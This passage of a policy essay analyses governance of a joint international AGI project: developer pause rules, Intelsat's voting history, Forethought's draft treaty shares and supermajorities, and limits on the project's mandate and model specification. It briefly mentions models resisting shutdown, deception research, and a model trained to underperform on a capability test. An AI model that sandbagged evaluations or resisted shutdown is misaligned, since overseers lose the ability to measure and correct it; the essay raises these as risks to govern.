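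In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years even though this attracts accusations of capture. That record doesn't show that a rule is fair, since a company can consistently favour rules that suit it. The design of his proposed law is a better reply. Small developers would be exempt because the duties begin near the frontier. As quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

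The charge is stronger against SAFA, where the leading companies would write the standards that determine which models need assessment. Giving outsiders a majority of the seats would help, as would publishing the tests so that new developers could see what they had to pass.

### A pause that brings governments together

Forethought proposes that when AI reaches a certain capability threshold, the US should pause development for one month and call a convention of states to negotiate how to govern what comes next. Governments wouldn't have to agree on any rules in advance, only to attend. This is useful because many of them won't take the subject seriously until the threshold is close.

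At first only the US would hold back. If it had a three-month lead, it would keep two.

A month is very little time to negotiate a treaty. In 1944 governments wrote the rules of the post-war monetary system at Bretton Woods in three weeks, but British and American officials had worked on drafts for about two years. The conference that finished the UN Charter in 1945 took two months and also began from a draft. A convention would need the same preparation, with a draft ready before anyone reached the threshold. Otherwise the delegates would spend the month on procedure, and the US would have to choose between resuming without an agreement and pausing longer than it had promised.

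Much would also depend on whether the US wanted to hold the meeting. The threshold would probably depend on data from American companies, and no treaty would yet exist to stop the US from ignoring it. The Star reported that President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in early October, although 21 countries and the EU had just asked for international oversight. The US and China have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Still, a convention of American allies looks more likely for now than one that includes China, and it would leave China, the main outside rival, free to continue.

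### Dividing the work: the Human Genome Project

Sponsors can also keep in step by dividing one job between them. In the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, twenty centres in six countries, including the US, Britain, Japan and China, each sequenced parts of human DNA. The centres kept their own staff and funders but agreed on a standard of accuracy. In 1996 the leading groups met in Bermuda and agreed that centres would release new stretches of more than about 1,000 DNA letters within a day, free for anyone to use.

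The daily releases were the main way to check on the centres. A centre that fell behind or withheld its results left a visible gap in a public database, and others could test the accuracy of what it had published. AI companies could divide safety research in a similar way. One company might look for ways to detect deception while another tested whether models resist being shut down, and each could repeat the other's experiments.

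The comparison does not extend to frontier models. Genome data, like CERN's results, gave nobody power over the others, so no centre lost by publishing first. Publishing model weights or training methods every day would help every rival and thief. The genome project also had a fixed end, and the genome could be divided into regions for different centres to sequence separately, whereas a company that held one part of a training method would still want the rest.

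Even so, an outsider turned the genome project into a race. In 1998 the company Celera announced that it would sequence the genome within three years. It could use the public data while restricting access to its own. The public project responded by moving its first draft up from 2001 to the spring of 2000. The faster draft did little harm, but a consortium of AI developers that sped up whenever an outsider came close would lose the caution it was set up to provide.

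### A 60-day wait between two developers

Suppose developer A is 90 days ahead of developer B. On day 0, A trains a model that reaches an agreed threshold. The two have promised a 60-day wait before anyone uses such a model to build a better one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that they otherwise work at the same pace and that a waiting developer makes no progress in capability. The outcome then depends heavily on how they word the rule:

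| Rule | A moves past the threshold | B moves past the threshold | A's smallest lead on the way | A's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Each waits 60 days at its own threshold | Day 60 | Day 150 | 30 days | 90 days |
| Both stop all capability work from day 0 to day 60 | Day 60 | Day 150 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Nobody uses a model above the threshold from day 0 to day 60 | Day 60 | Day 90 | 30 days | 30 days |
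| Nobody moves past the threshold before day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 | 0 days | 0 days |

A common date can favour either side. If both projects have to stop work, A keeps its whole lead. If the rule only bars the use of models above the threshold, B loses nothing because it has no such model. B keeps working while A waits and ends up 60 days closer to A.

If each project waits at its own threshold, neither gains on the other in the end, but A has to trust B because A waits first. By the time A resumes, its lead has shrunk to 30 days. B is due to start waiting on day 90, and if it breaks its promise, A's lead stays at 30 days. With a 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's range, B would have caught up before its own wait began. A leader should therefore insist that the follower's wait is already required by law, or that inspectors are in place, before it begins its own.

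Under the rule Anthropic has adopted, a waiting company can continue its research with older models, so it loses less time. If the new model would have doubled the pace of research, a 60-day wait sets A back by only 30 days, and B's gain in the fourth row of the table also falls from 60 days to 30.

The same arithmetic applies to an outsider that never waits. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so a complete stop of 60 days would reduce the lead to about a month, and a second stop for the next model would eliminate it. Parekh reports a longer estimate from Amodei, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Even with that lead, repeated waits that bound only American companies would eventually put China in front, unless export controls also slowed China down.

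### When a wait isn't enough

A wait gives developers time, but it doesn't make winning less attractive. If research speeds up sharply past the threshold, A's 90-day lead can still grow to the equivalent of years of ordinary progress, even after both developers have waited 60 days. Both also have good reason to spend the wait stockpiling chips and preparing the next training run so they can start quickly when it ends.

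Keeping separate projects in step is enough if arriving first brings only ordinary commercial rewards, the sponsors can detect a breach within days, and outsiders lag by more than the combined length of all the planned waits. Each company then mainly needs protection from being the only careful one, which a legally required wait checked by inspectors provides. These conditions may hold for the next few models if progress stays near twice its old pace.

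If the first developer past the threshold could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the sponsors have to change what the winner gets. A ceiling that holds until the slower developers catch up does this temporarily, as the last row of the table shows. But it leaves the developers level, and in the race model, rivals who know they are level take the fewest precautions. The sponsors would therefore have to keep the ceiling in place, or raise it only in steps too small for anyone to get far ahead. If they can't, only merging the projects removes the incentive to race, and the sponsors must also share control of the resulting AI. Otherwise they will compete for control of the joint project.

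## Choosing the sponsors and dividing the votes

Control of a joint project depends on which members it admits and how they divide the votes. Forethought's draft takes most of its approach to both from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. Intelsat started with a small group of countries, gave the US most of the votes, and promised to renegotiate the terms a few years later.

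### How Intelsat began

In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the US could win the space race. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite communications system, and Kennedy announced both in May. The US was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites. It also wanted to spread American culture in developing countries and keep them from becoming communist.

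Without a government project, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built a private satellite network. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. Most international telephone traffic was between the US and Europe, so the company had little commercial reason to cover the rest of the world. Its network would have done little for American influence in poor countries.

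In 1962 Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other nations. Telecommunications companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The US had not yet consulted any other nation and had no serious plan for how an international project would work.

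Within a month, American officials decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. They feared the Soviet Union would cause delays and expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The US insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. Fifteen countries signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964, and it bound eleven of them immediately, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). Congress had created Comsat only two years earlier.

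Comsat was both the American member of Intelsat, with by far the largest share, and the manager of the whole system. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) let Comsat draft the budgets, recommend the type of satellite and select most contractors. A committee of the members' representatives had to approve contracts above $500,000. It also had to approve Comsat's pay as manager, and Comsat's votes alone were not enough to do so.

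### The votes in 1964

The negotiators based each member's share of the costs, ownership and votes on its expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The treaty gave Comsat 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and fifteen other countries 18.4% between them.

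The American share was 61%. Forethought gives it as 60.1%, probably because someone swapped two digits. The treaty allowed new members to take up to 17% of the shares, with the existing members' shares shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6%, which kept the US in the majority, while a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%.

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite and the budget, needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 points. Even with the 8.5 points held by Canada, Japan and Australia, the US needed at least 4 more from Europe. Britain, France or West Germany could each provide that many. The Europeans could block a decision only if all three opposed it along with most of the smaller countries.

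Even then, they could often only delay it. If the committee hadn't agreed after 60 days on certain budgets, contracts or launches, or on the type of satellite for global coverage, 8.5 extra points were enough, which is exactly what Canada, Japan and Australia had between them.

New members weakened the Europeans further. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they, the US and its three non-European partners could together reach the higher threshold without any European support. So Europe could lose its power to block decisions without anyone amending the treaty. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, but members may not bother to force a vote they know they will lose.

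### What the US gained and gave up

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the treaty provided for new ones later. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the second round of talks. The US therefore tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible. The treaty set a target of January 1970 for replacing them but kept them in force until the new terms were ready, in February 1973.

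The second Intelsat negotiation took three conferences between 1969 and 1971, and a compromise from Japan and Australia made the final agreement possible. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, an American negotiator described Intelsat before that agreement as "very much a creature of the United States".

The new treaty, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), changed this. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members shared any excess equally. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes from at least four board members, or the support of all but three members, however many votes they had. The US could still defeat a proposal under the first rule, but under the second it needed three other members on its side. A paper from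 the Belgian Chamber of Representatives lists the end of the American veto among the main changes.

Comsat also had to hand management over to Intelsat's own staff after a six-year transition. A new assembly gave each country one vote on treaty amendments and general policy. Members could set up regional satellite systems if they followed an agreed procedure, although the US had wanted Intelsat to keep a worldwide monopoly.

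By then, the US had achieved most of its aims. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965. It covered every continent in 1969, two years later than the treaty had planned but in time to broadcast the moon landing. It used geostationary satellites, which the American armed forces also preferred. These stay above one point on the ground, so they work with simpler ground stations. In return, the allies got free use of inventions from Intelsat's contracts, some of the manufacturing work if their bids were competitive, and eventually a much larger say.

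Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then faced competition from domestic and regional satellites and later from fibre-optic cables. Competition in rich countries forced it to lower its prices, and because it had to charge everyone the same, it also earned less in poor countries. After the Cold War, the US cared less about winning influence through satellites. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

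### What a satellite network can show about AGI

Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large lead may choose to share control of an important technology. The US had the money and technology to build a network alone, and its allies had put little pressure on it to cooperate. The history also supports Forethought's advice to start with a small group and interim terms, because starting this way let the parties postpone their hardest disagreements.

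It is much weaker evidence that the US would later accept less control over a superintelligence. By 1973, other countries had begun to catch up in satellites, and no country could use a communications network to coerce others. An AGI project's lead might grow instead. If its treaty also kept the interim terms in force until everyone agreed on new ones, the US could keep its majority by not agreeing.

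The US also needed other countries' consent throughout, because a satellite link was useless without ground stations at both ends. It now depends even more on its allies for AI chips, which should help them get better terms before AGI exists. But Forethought points out that more equal partners may negotiate for longer, and that Intelsat's interim deal was quick partly because Europe had so little bargaining power. The US might also stop depending on its allies once it has enough chips or can make its own.

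Military uses are another problem. Intelsat could be mainly commercial because the armed forces had their own classified satellites, though American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. A superintelligence could plan operations, design weapons and attack computer networks, so its sponsors couldn't share every invention with every member as Intelsat did. They would probably have to separate the right to vote on the project from access to its secrets.

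### Nine founders, without Taiwan or China

Forethought's draft names nine founding members. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chipmakers can't currently replace. All nine are also democracies, which Forethought prefers as sponsors for separate reasons.

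The founders could then invite any other government or economic area to buy shares and join as an ordinary member. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could join too, but without votes. Forethought concedes that having so few founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the US a real say.

Taiwan should also be a founder by Forethought's own criterion of power over the chip supply, but the draft leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. According to a footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of the draft, Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses in some international bodies, and might get its shares at a discount in exchange for building chip plants. China isn't a founder either, because Forethought assumes that the US would refuse, but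 under the draft it would be invited to join as an ordinary member.

Excluding Taiwan to attract China is a doubtful trade, because the project would give up a founding member with real leverage for a country that might never join. If China refused, the founders would have offended their most important supplier for nothing. They could instead leave a founder's seat open for Taiwan and decide whether to fill it once they knew China's answer. But China might then demand that they permanently close the seat as a condition of joining.

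### Dividing the shares

Votes in the project would follow equity, meaning ownership of shares. The draft divides the equity like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| US | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to ordinary members, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it keeps to the limits on training and doesn't attack members. Half of the reserved 10% would be divided equally among these countries, and the other half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9% of the equity and the smallest countries about 0.03%. India's reserved share wouldn't be enough for a board seat, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

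Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. The draft doesn't specify who would pay for the reserved shares. If the other shareholders paid for them, and buyers took all the shares for sale, a $1 trillion training run would cost the US about $578 billion and the other eight founders a combined $167 billion.

The draft also leaves open how those eight divide their 15%. With equal shares, each would have about 1.9%. If they divided it by population, Japan would have about 4.4%, but New Zealand and the Netherlands would each have less than 1%. Both could then lose their seats on the board, even though the Netherlands would be a founder because of its control over chipmaking. The eight should therefore agree on a minimum share for each before starting talks with the US.

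### When the US could decide alone

With 52% of the votes, the US would decide all ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as changes to the model specification, would need two-thirds of the votes. The US and the other eight founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision if they all agreed. No major decision could pass without the US, because all the others combined would have only 48%.

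The US would normally need another 14.7 points from other members to make major decisions. But shares held by companies carry no vote, and the draft doesn't specify whether they still count towards the total. If companies bought all 23 points and the project left them out of the count, the US would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make major decisions alone.

The US could also have a two-thirds majority on the first day, before any company had bought anything. The project would sell its 23 points in stages, and shares that nobody owns presumably carry no vote, so the US would lose that majority only as other governments bought shares. Yet the project would make some of its most important choices at the start, including which company to hire and what the first model specification should say.

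It is also unclear whether the reserved 10 points carry votes. Forethought ties votes to equity, but lists influence over decisions as something that members get and non-members in good standing don't. If the reserved shares had no vote, the US would reach two-thirds sooner:

| Shares left out of the count | Votes counted | US share of votes | Can the US make major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
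| None | 100 | 52.0% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |
| The reserved 10 points | 90 | 57.8% | No, it needs 8 more points |
| All 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| The reserved 10 points and 12 of those for sale | 78 | 66.7% | Yes, just |
| The reserved 10 points and all 23 for sale | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The allies would then have only one check left. The main text of the proposal requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, in addition to two-thirds of the votes. That means six of the nine founders, so the US would need five allies. Any four founders could block a decision, so the four chip countries could do so together. But the draft treaty's voting clause requires only two-thirds of the votes. If governments signed the treaty as it stands, the allies might have no say in major decisions.

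This looks like an oversight, and one extra sentence in the treaty would correct it. The drafters should also change the vote count, because two checks are safer than one. They could require two-thirds of all 100 points, including points that no voting member holds. Or they could copy Intelsat's early rule and require the largest member's votes plus a fixed number of points, say 10. The US could then never pass a major decision alone, however many shares companies bought.

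Neither change would protect the allies from a large new member. If China bought 15 of the points for sale, it and the US would together hold 67% of the votes and could outvote the other eight founders combined. Newcomers could weaken Europe in Intelsat in the same way. Only the founders' separate right of consent protects the allies from this, so they should treat that right as the most valuable part of the deal.

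### Other ways to count votes

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) finds every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way, because it is hard to let a group act efficiently while protecting each member's interests. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Countries readily join a body that requires unanimity, but such a body struggles to decide anything. Majority voting is faster but puts off countries that expect to lose, and weighted voting attracts powerful countries but disadvantages weaker ones. The overview is an informal survey that relies partly on conversations with language models, so its details need checking.

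By a rough calculation, a unanimity rule would block 61% of proposals if each of the nine founders independently had a 10% chance of objecting to each one. Under the same assumption, a rule that required approval from the US and five other founders would block only about 10%, nearly always because the US objected.

**Equal votes.** At CERN, each member state has one vote. Under that rule, the US would have one of the nine founders' votes, or 11%, and any five countries could outvote it. The US would almost certainly refuse those terms. Equal votes also don't guarantee equal power. The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik in 1971 as a rival to Intelsat. Its treaty let two-thirds of the board members decide if they couldn't all agree (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972), but the other members still depended on Soviet satellites.

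**A high threshold.** The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, requires 85% of its weighted votes to amend its rules or change members' shares. The US has slightly more than 15%, so it is the only country that can block these changes alone. With an 85% threshold in the AGI project, the US would need 33 more points from other members. The eight other founders would together be one point short of a veto, because their 15 points would leave everyone else with exactly 85.

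**A double majority.** For most matters, the Council of the European Union requires the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Among the nine founders, the same rule would require at least five countries with 65% of their combined population. The US has about 45% of that population, so it could block any decision alone but would need at least four partners to pass one. The EU also requires a blocking minority to include at least four countries. Intelsat's later rules were similar, in that all but three board members could overrule the rest. Adding such a requirement would remove the US veto, making the US less likely to agree to the arrangement.

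The draft's combination of weighted votes and founders' consent is a reasonable compromise between these. It gives the US a veto and day-to-day control but, if the treaty includes both requirements, the US would need the support of five allies for the most important decisions. The allies might accept such small shares, since the UK and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they have about 3% and 1% of the votes. But the main risk in joining a bank is that it will lend its members' money badly. Security organisations more often require unanimity, as NATO does, and the allies may want the same for a few decisions about military use.

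### Fixed weights or a count of people

MacAskill and Hadshar reject weighting votes by population, though it would seem fairer than giving the US 52% because of its lead in AI. They argue that populations could grow very quickly after AGI, since a country might create digital citizens or raise children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If every person had an equal vote, the country whose population grew fastest could take over the project.

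Suppose New Zealand could double its population of about 5 million every month by running digital people on its computers. Within eight months it would outnumber the other eight founders combined. The others would probably respond by creating digital citizens too, and the votes would go to whoever had the most computing power.

Fixed weights remove this incentive, but the draft doesn't fix them completely, because half of the reserved 10% depends on population. A country that could count digital citizens might take nearly all of those 5 points, which could decide a close vote if the reserved shares carry votes. The treaty should specify whose count to use and for which year.

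Fixing the weights also has drawbacks. People born after the count would add nothing to their country's vote, so countries with growing populations would slowly lose influence per person. Fixed weights would also leave out any digital people who deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that weights that start out proportional could become very disproportionate. Something similar has happened at the World Bank, where votes follow ownership shares. These shares roughly matched members' contributions when it was founded, but some large shareholders, especially the US, now have more influence than their current contributions would justify.

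The draft's voting weights would be very unequal from the start. MacAskill and Hadshar object to one vote per country because, by their estimate, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US, though the number of UN members that small is closer to 60. Under the draft, if the reserved shares carry votes, an American would have roughly 240 times as much voting power as an Indian. This disparity may be justified as a concession to US bargaining power, needed to get the US to join, but it isn't fair.

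Sponsors could limit the unfairness by fixing the weights for a set period, then revising them based on a count that nobody could inflate, such as the number of people alive when the treaty was signed. They would have to write the new formula into the original treaty. Otherwise the US could veto any revision that reduced its share, and would have good reason to do so once the project had succeeded.

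### When the sponsors are companies

A consortium of companies would need different voting rules, because companies can buy each other. If three companies had equal votes and major decisions needed two-thirds, any two could decide together, and one that bought another could decide alone. Votes based on computing power would encourage the members to compete for chips. If all three were American, one government could put pressure on every member at once, so three votes might give little more protection than one. MacAskill and Hadshar add that corporate governance was never designed for political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. A company consortium should therefore cancel the extra votes when one sponsor buys another, and reserve enough votes for outsiders that the companies can't make major decisions without them. Comsat set a precedent for outside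 directors by having three presidential appointees on its board, but the other twelve directors could have outvoted them.

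## Writing limits into the mandate

Voting rules determine who controls a joint project, but the sponsors must also decide what a vote can authorize. They set these limits in the founding treaty, where one loosely worded phrase can give the project powers that no government meant to grant.

### Conferred and implied powers

An international organisation has only the powers that its members give it, which lawyers call the principle of speciality. Courts weaken this limit by also recognising implied powers, which the organisation needs for its work but its treaty doesn't mention. Two opinions from the International Court of Justice show how implied powers can expand and where they can end.

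In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte. The UN then asked the International Court of Justice whether it could claim compensation for attacks on its staff, as a government can when another state wrongs its citizens. The UN Charter mentions no such power, but in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the court found that the UN had it. The judges reasoned that the UN must send people to dangerous places, and that staff who depend on their own governments for protection can't work independently. The power therefore arose "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". All 15 judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, and 11 agreed that it could also claim for the victim's.

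In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949), the American judge argued for a stricter test, under which an organisation has an implied power only if it needs that power to exercise one its treaty expressly grants. The victims' governments could already bring their claims, so he saw no need for the UN to do so.

The choice of test would greatly affect an AI project's powers. Suppose its treaty gives it the aim of preventing destabilising uses of AI and the express power to approve members' training runs. Under Hackworth's test, it could probably inspect members' data centres, because it needs to see training runs to judge them. Under the majority's test, it could also argue that it needs the power to shut down a data centre in a country that never joined, since preventing destabilising uses is one of its duties. Sponsors who want Hackworth's stricter test can write it into the treaty.

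The second opinion went the other way. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health. The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to answer, by 11 votes to 3, because the question lay outside the WHO's work. The last of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution is a catch-all for "all necessary action" to attain its objective, but even that didn't cover the question. The WHO would have to treat the same injuries whether or not the weapon was legal, so it didn't need to know. The court added that a proper vote can't make a decision lawful if the organisation had no power to take it.

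This offers sponsors of an AI project only limited comfort, because the International Court of Justice relied partly on the fact that another body, the UN itself, already dealt with weapons and the use of force. No other body deals with superintelligence. The judges also found that the WHO had not made a practice of ruling on the legality of weapons. Years of unopposed practice might have changed the result, since the court had accepted in 1949 that the UN's rights depend partly on how its functions have "developed in practice".

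The UN Security Council shows how practice can replace a written plan. The drafters of the UN Charter expected states to make troops available to the Security Council under standing agreements. According to the Council of Europe (2018), states were unwilling to sign any, so the Security Council authorises countries to "take all necessary measures" themselves. The Global Governance Forum (2024) argues that the UN as a whole has expanded far beyond the powers its Charter expressly provides.

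An AI treaty could state that the project gains no new powers through practice, however long members tolerate it. The treaty also needs to name a court to interpret the project's powers. Forethought's draft treaty names none, so the board would interpret its own powers. States can't be relied on to agree about those powers. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ* describes how sharply they differed in the WHO case over whether organisations should do anything their treaties don't spell out.

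### Two mandates that went further

Soon after the Second World War, governments considered two plans to put a strategic industry under an international body with real authority over states. One plan failed, and the other created a body that lasted 50 years.

On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. Under his plan, set out in the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. It would also own or manage all atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license the rest. This would make cheating easier to detect, because inspectors who found anyone else running a dangerous plant wouldn't have to work out what it was for.

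Baruch listed five kinds of violation, including possessing a bomb and seizing one of the Authority's plants, and wanted the treaty to set the penalties in advance. No great power could veto a punishment. A state that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which Baruch thought left too little time for long debates. The US would dispose of its own bombs only once the system of control was working.

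Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported. Only the US had any. The Baruch Plan never took effect, but the veto clause may not have been the reason. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that any agreement was possible or even desirable.

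Still, an AI treaty that removed its strongest sponsor's veto would be unlikely to succeed. In a case study of the UN Charter for Forethought, van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that the great powers' veto in the Security Council was close to inevitable.

Baruch also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, partly so it could recognise misuse and partly because this lead would give it power beyond its legal authority. A leading AI project would have this kind of power whether or not its sponsors wanted it to.

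The European Coal and Steel Community came closer to a limited mandate. In 1951, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951), which created a High Authority of nine people who could take no instructions from any government. The Authority's decisions were binding. It could fine companies, and member states had to collect the fines through their own legal systems.

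The High Authority ranked above the member states within this one industry, but the treaty restricted its powers. An annex listed the products that counted as coal and steel, and only a unanimous Council of ministers could add to the list. The High Authority couldn't change who owned the companies, and could intervene directly in production only when "absolutely necessary".

Its penalties against states were also limited. If a state disobeyed, the High Authority could withhold money it owed that state, or let the other members depart from the common market's rules to offset the damage, for instance by taxing the state's coal. Either step needed a two-thirds vote of the Council, and the state could appeal to the Community's court. If the penalties didn't work, the High Authority could not send troops and had to take the matter back to the Council.

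An AI project could copy these limits on penalties, but a list of products wouldn't confine it in the same way. Control over steel gave the High Authority little influence over schools or elections, whereas a superintelligence could act in every field. An AI mandate therefore has to list permitted actions, not just name an industry.

### A closed list of functions

Forethought's draft has no closed list. Members promise to contribute money or services and keep to the training limit, but also to "abide by the other agreements of Intelsat for AGI". Read literally, that clause would let a majority bind all members to an agreement on their export policies or electricity prices. The sponsors could replace the clause with a list such as training models, selling access to them and inspecting members' large training runs. They should introduce the list with "only" and leave out any catch-all like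 the WHO's.

The project's aim needs the same care, because courts derive implied powers from it. Forethought's summary of the plan includes the aim of preventing destructive or destabilising uses of AI, but the preamble to its draft treaty mentions only building safe, secure and beneficial AGI. The preamble's narrower aim is better. A body whose only task is to build AGI can do so regardless of what a foreign laboratory is doing, so under the reasoning in the WHO case it would struggle to claim an implied power to close the laboratory.

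A closed list can still leave a loophole if the board can change the numbers in it. Forethought lets the project vary the limit of 10^27 operations and doesn't count this as a major decision, so the US could lower the limit alone. If it chose 10^26, Germany and the Netherlands, both founders, would need the project's approval before their European laboratory, EFAI, could use a full year's computing on one model.

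A permanently fixed limit wouldn't work, because training methods keep improving. The treaty could let a simple majority lower the limit by up to a factor of three each year, roughly in line with those improvements, and require a supermajority for a faster reduction.

No list will cover every case. According to the encyclopedia article *European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC)*, the coal and steel treaty laid down detailed rules, while later European treaties gave only a general framework. Detailed rules go out of date quickly, especially for AI, which changes faster than steelmaking. The coal and steel treaty let the High Authority act in unforeseen cases, but only with the Council's unanimous consent and only to serve the Community's existing purposes. An AI treaty could include the same rule.

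### Decisions that need a supermajority

The draft treaty reserves nine decisions for a two-thirds majority:

1. Which company to hire to develop AGI.
2. What constraints to put on the model specification.
3. When to deploy a model.
4. Whether to give a private company the intellectual property.
5. When to release a model's weights.
6. Whether to exclude a country or company that wants to join and accepts the rules.
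7. Whether a non-member is in good standing.
8. How to amend the treaty.
9. How to enforce the project's agreements.

Forethought introduces this list with "include", so the list is open-ended. An open-ended list of powers is dangerous, but an open-ended list can be useful here if doubtful cases count as major. The draft doesn't specify who decides the doubtful cases. If a simple majority decides them, the US can classify a decision as minor and then make it alone.

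The treaty also needs to define "deploy." If it means only selling a model to customers, a simple majority could use an unreleased model for AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. The treaty should count internal use as deployment, at least for research on more capable models. The list also omits military use, which the allies would probably want included.

A supermajority rule protects members best when doing nothing is safe, as with a vote to release the weights, which stay private if the vote fails. When a vote to enforce a rule fails, whoever broke the rule goes unpunished. No supermajority can form without the US, so the US could block any case against itself. A narrower version of Baruch's proposal would fix this by taking away an accused member's vote only in its own case.

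The eighth decision can undo the others, because a majority large enough to amend the treaty can also delete its limits. Under the coal and steel treaty, ordinary amendments needed ratification by every member state. Smaller changes to how the High Authority used its powers needed the support of the Authority and five-sixths of the Council, a court ruling that they were permissible, and three-quarters of the votes cast in the Community's assembly. These smaller changes couldn't alter the Community's basic aims or the balance between its institutions.

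An AI treaty could use a similar split, applying the lighter procedure to technical thresholds and requiring unanimity among the founders for limits on the project itself. One founder could then block a sensible correction for years, so the list of decisions that require unanimity should be short.

### Limits on the model specification

Forethought wants the constraints on the specification to prevent the AI "from being loyal to any single country or any single person", but the draft gives this only as an example of what a supermajority might decide. A prohibition in the treaty itself would be stronger, because it would already apply when the first model began training, and because sponsors couldn't remove it without amending the treaty.

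The wording is also too narrow. It would allow an AI that was loyal to two countries, a political party or the company that trained it. It would even allow an AI that obeyed every order from the board. Since the US alone decides ordinary questions, such an AI would in practice obey the US on those questions.

A better rule would require the AI to refuse any order outside the project's listed functions, whoever gives it. The rule should cover every model the project trains or uses, including test versions and systems its AI builds. Developers often keep research versions that lack the usual refusals, and someone who wanted to seize power would choose one of those.

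This rule would require the AI to interpret the treaty. If the board cited an emergency and ordered it to cut the power to a foreign data centre, the AI would have to judge whether the order was lawful, possibly within minutes and with only the facts the board had given it. If it's too willing to refuse, the project may be unable to act in a real emergency, and if it's too willing to comply, the rule has no effect. Sponsors could reduce the problem by naming some actions that the AI must always refuse, such as attacking a state or hiding its activities from a sponsor's inspectors.

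### Capping dangerous capabilities

Sponsors could also restrict what the AI can do. Forethought proposes limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting useful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. This could help governments manage the risks, weaken the incentive to race and make the project more acceptable to companies. Forethought isn't sure whether this is technically feasible.

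The draft treaty applies this idea to members' own projects by letting a member exceed the training limit only if its model can't "meaningfully automate AI R&D". The word "meaningfully" leaves too much to the inspector's judgment. OpenAI's agents already finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive, so a strict inspector could reject almost any frontier model that writes code. A lenient one could approve every model until one replaced all human researchers.

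The treaty could instead set a maximum score on a secret set of research tasks, which an outside panel would update each year. That would be clearer, but developers could train a model to underperform on the test. AI research skills are also hard to separate from ordinary programming skills, since a model that can debug a bank's software can debug a training program. Sponsors may therefore have to allow the capability and ban its use for frontier research, a ban that would be easier to define but harder to check.

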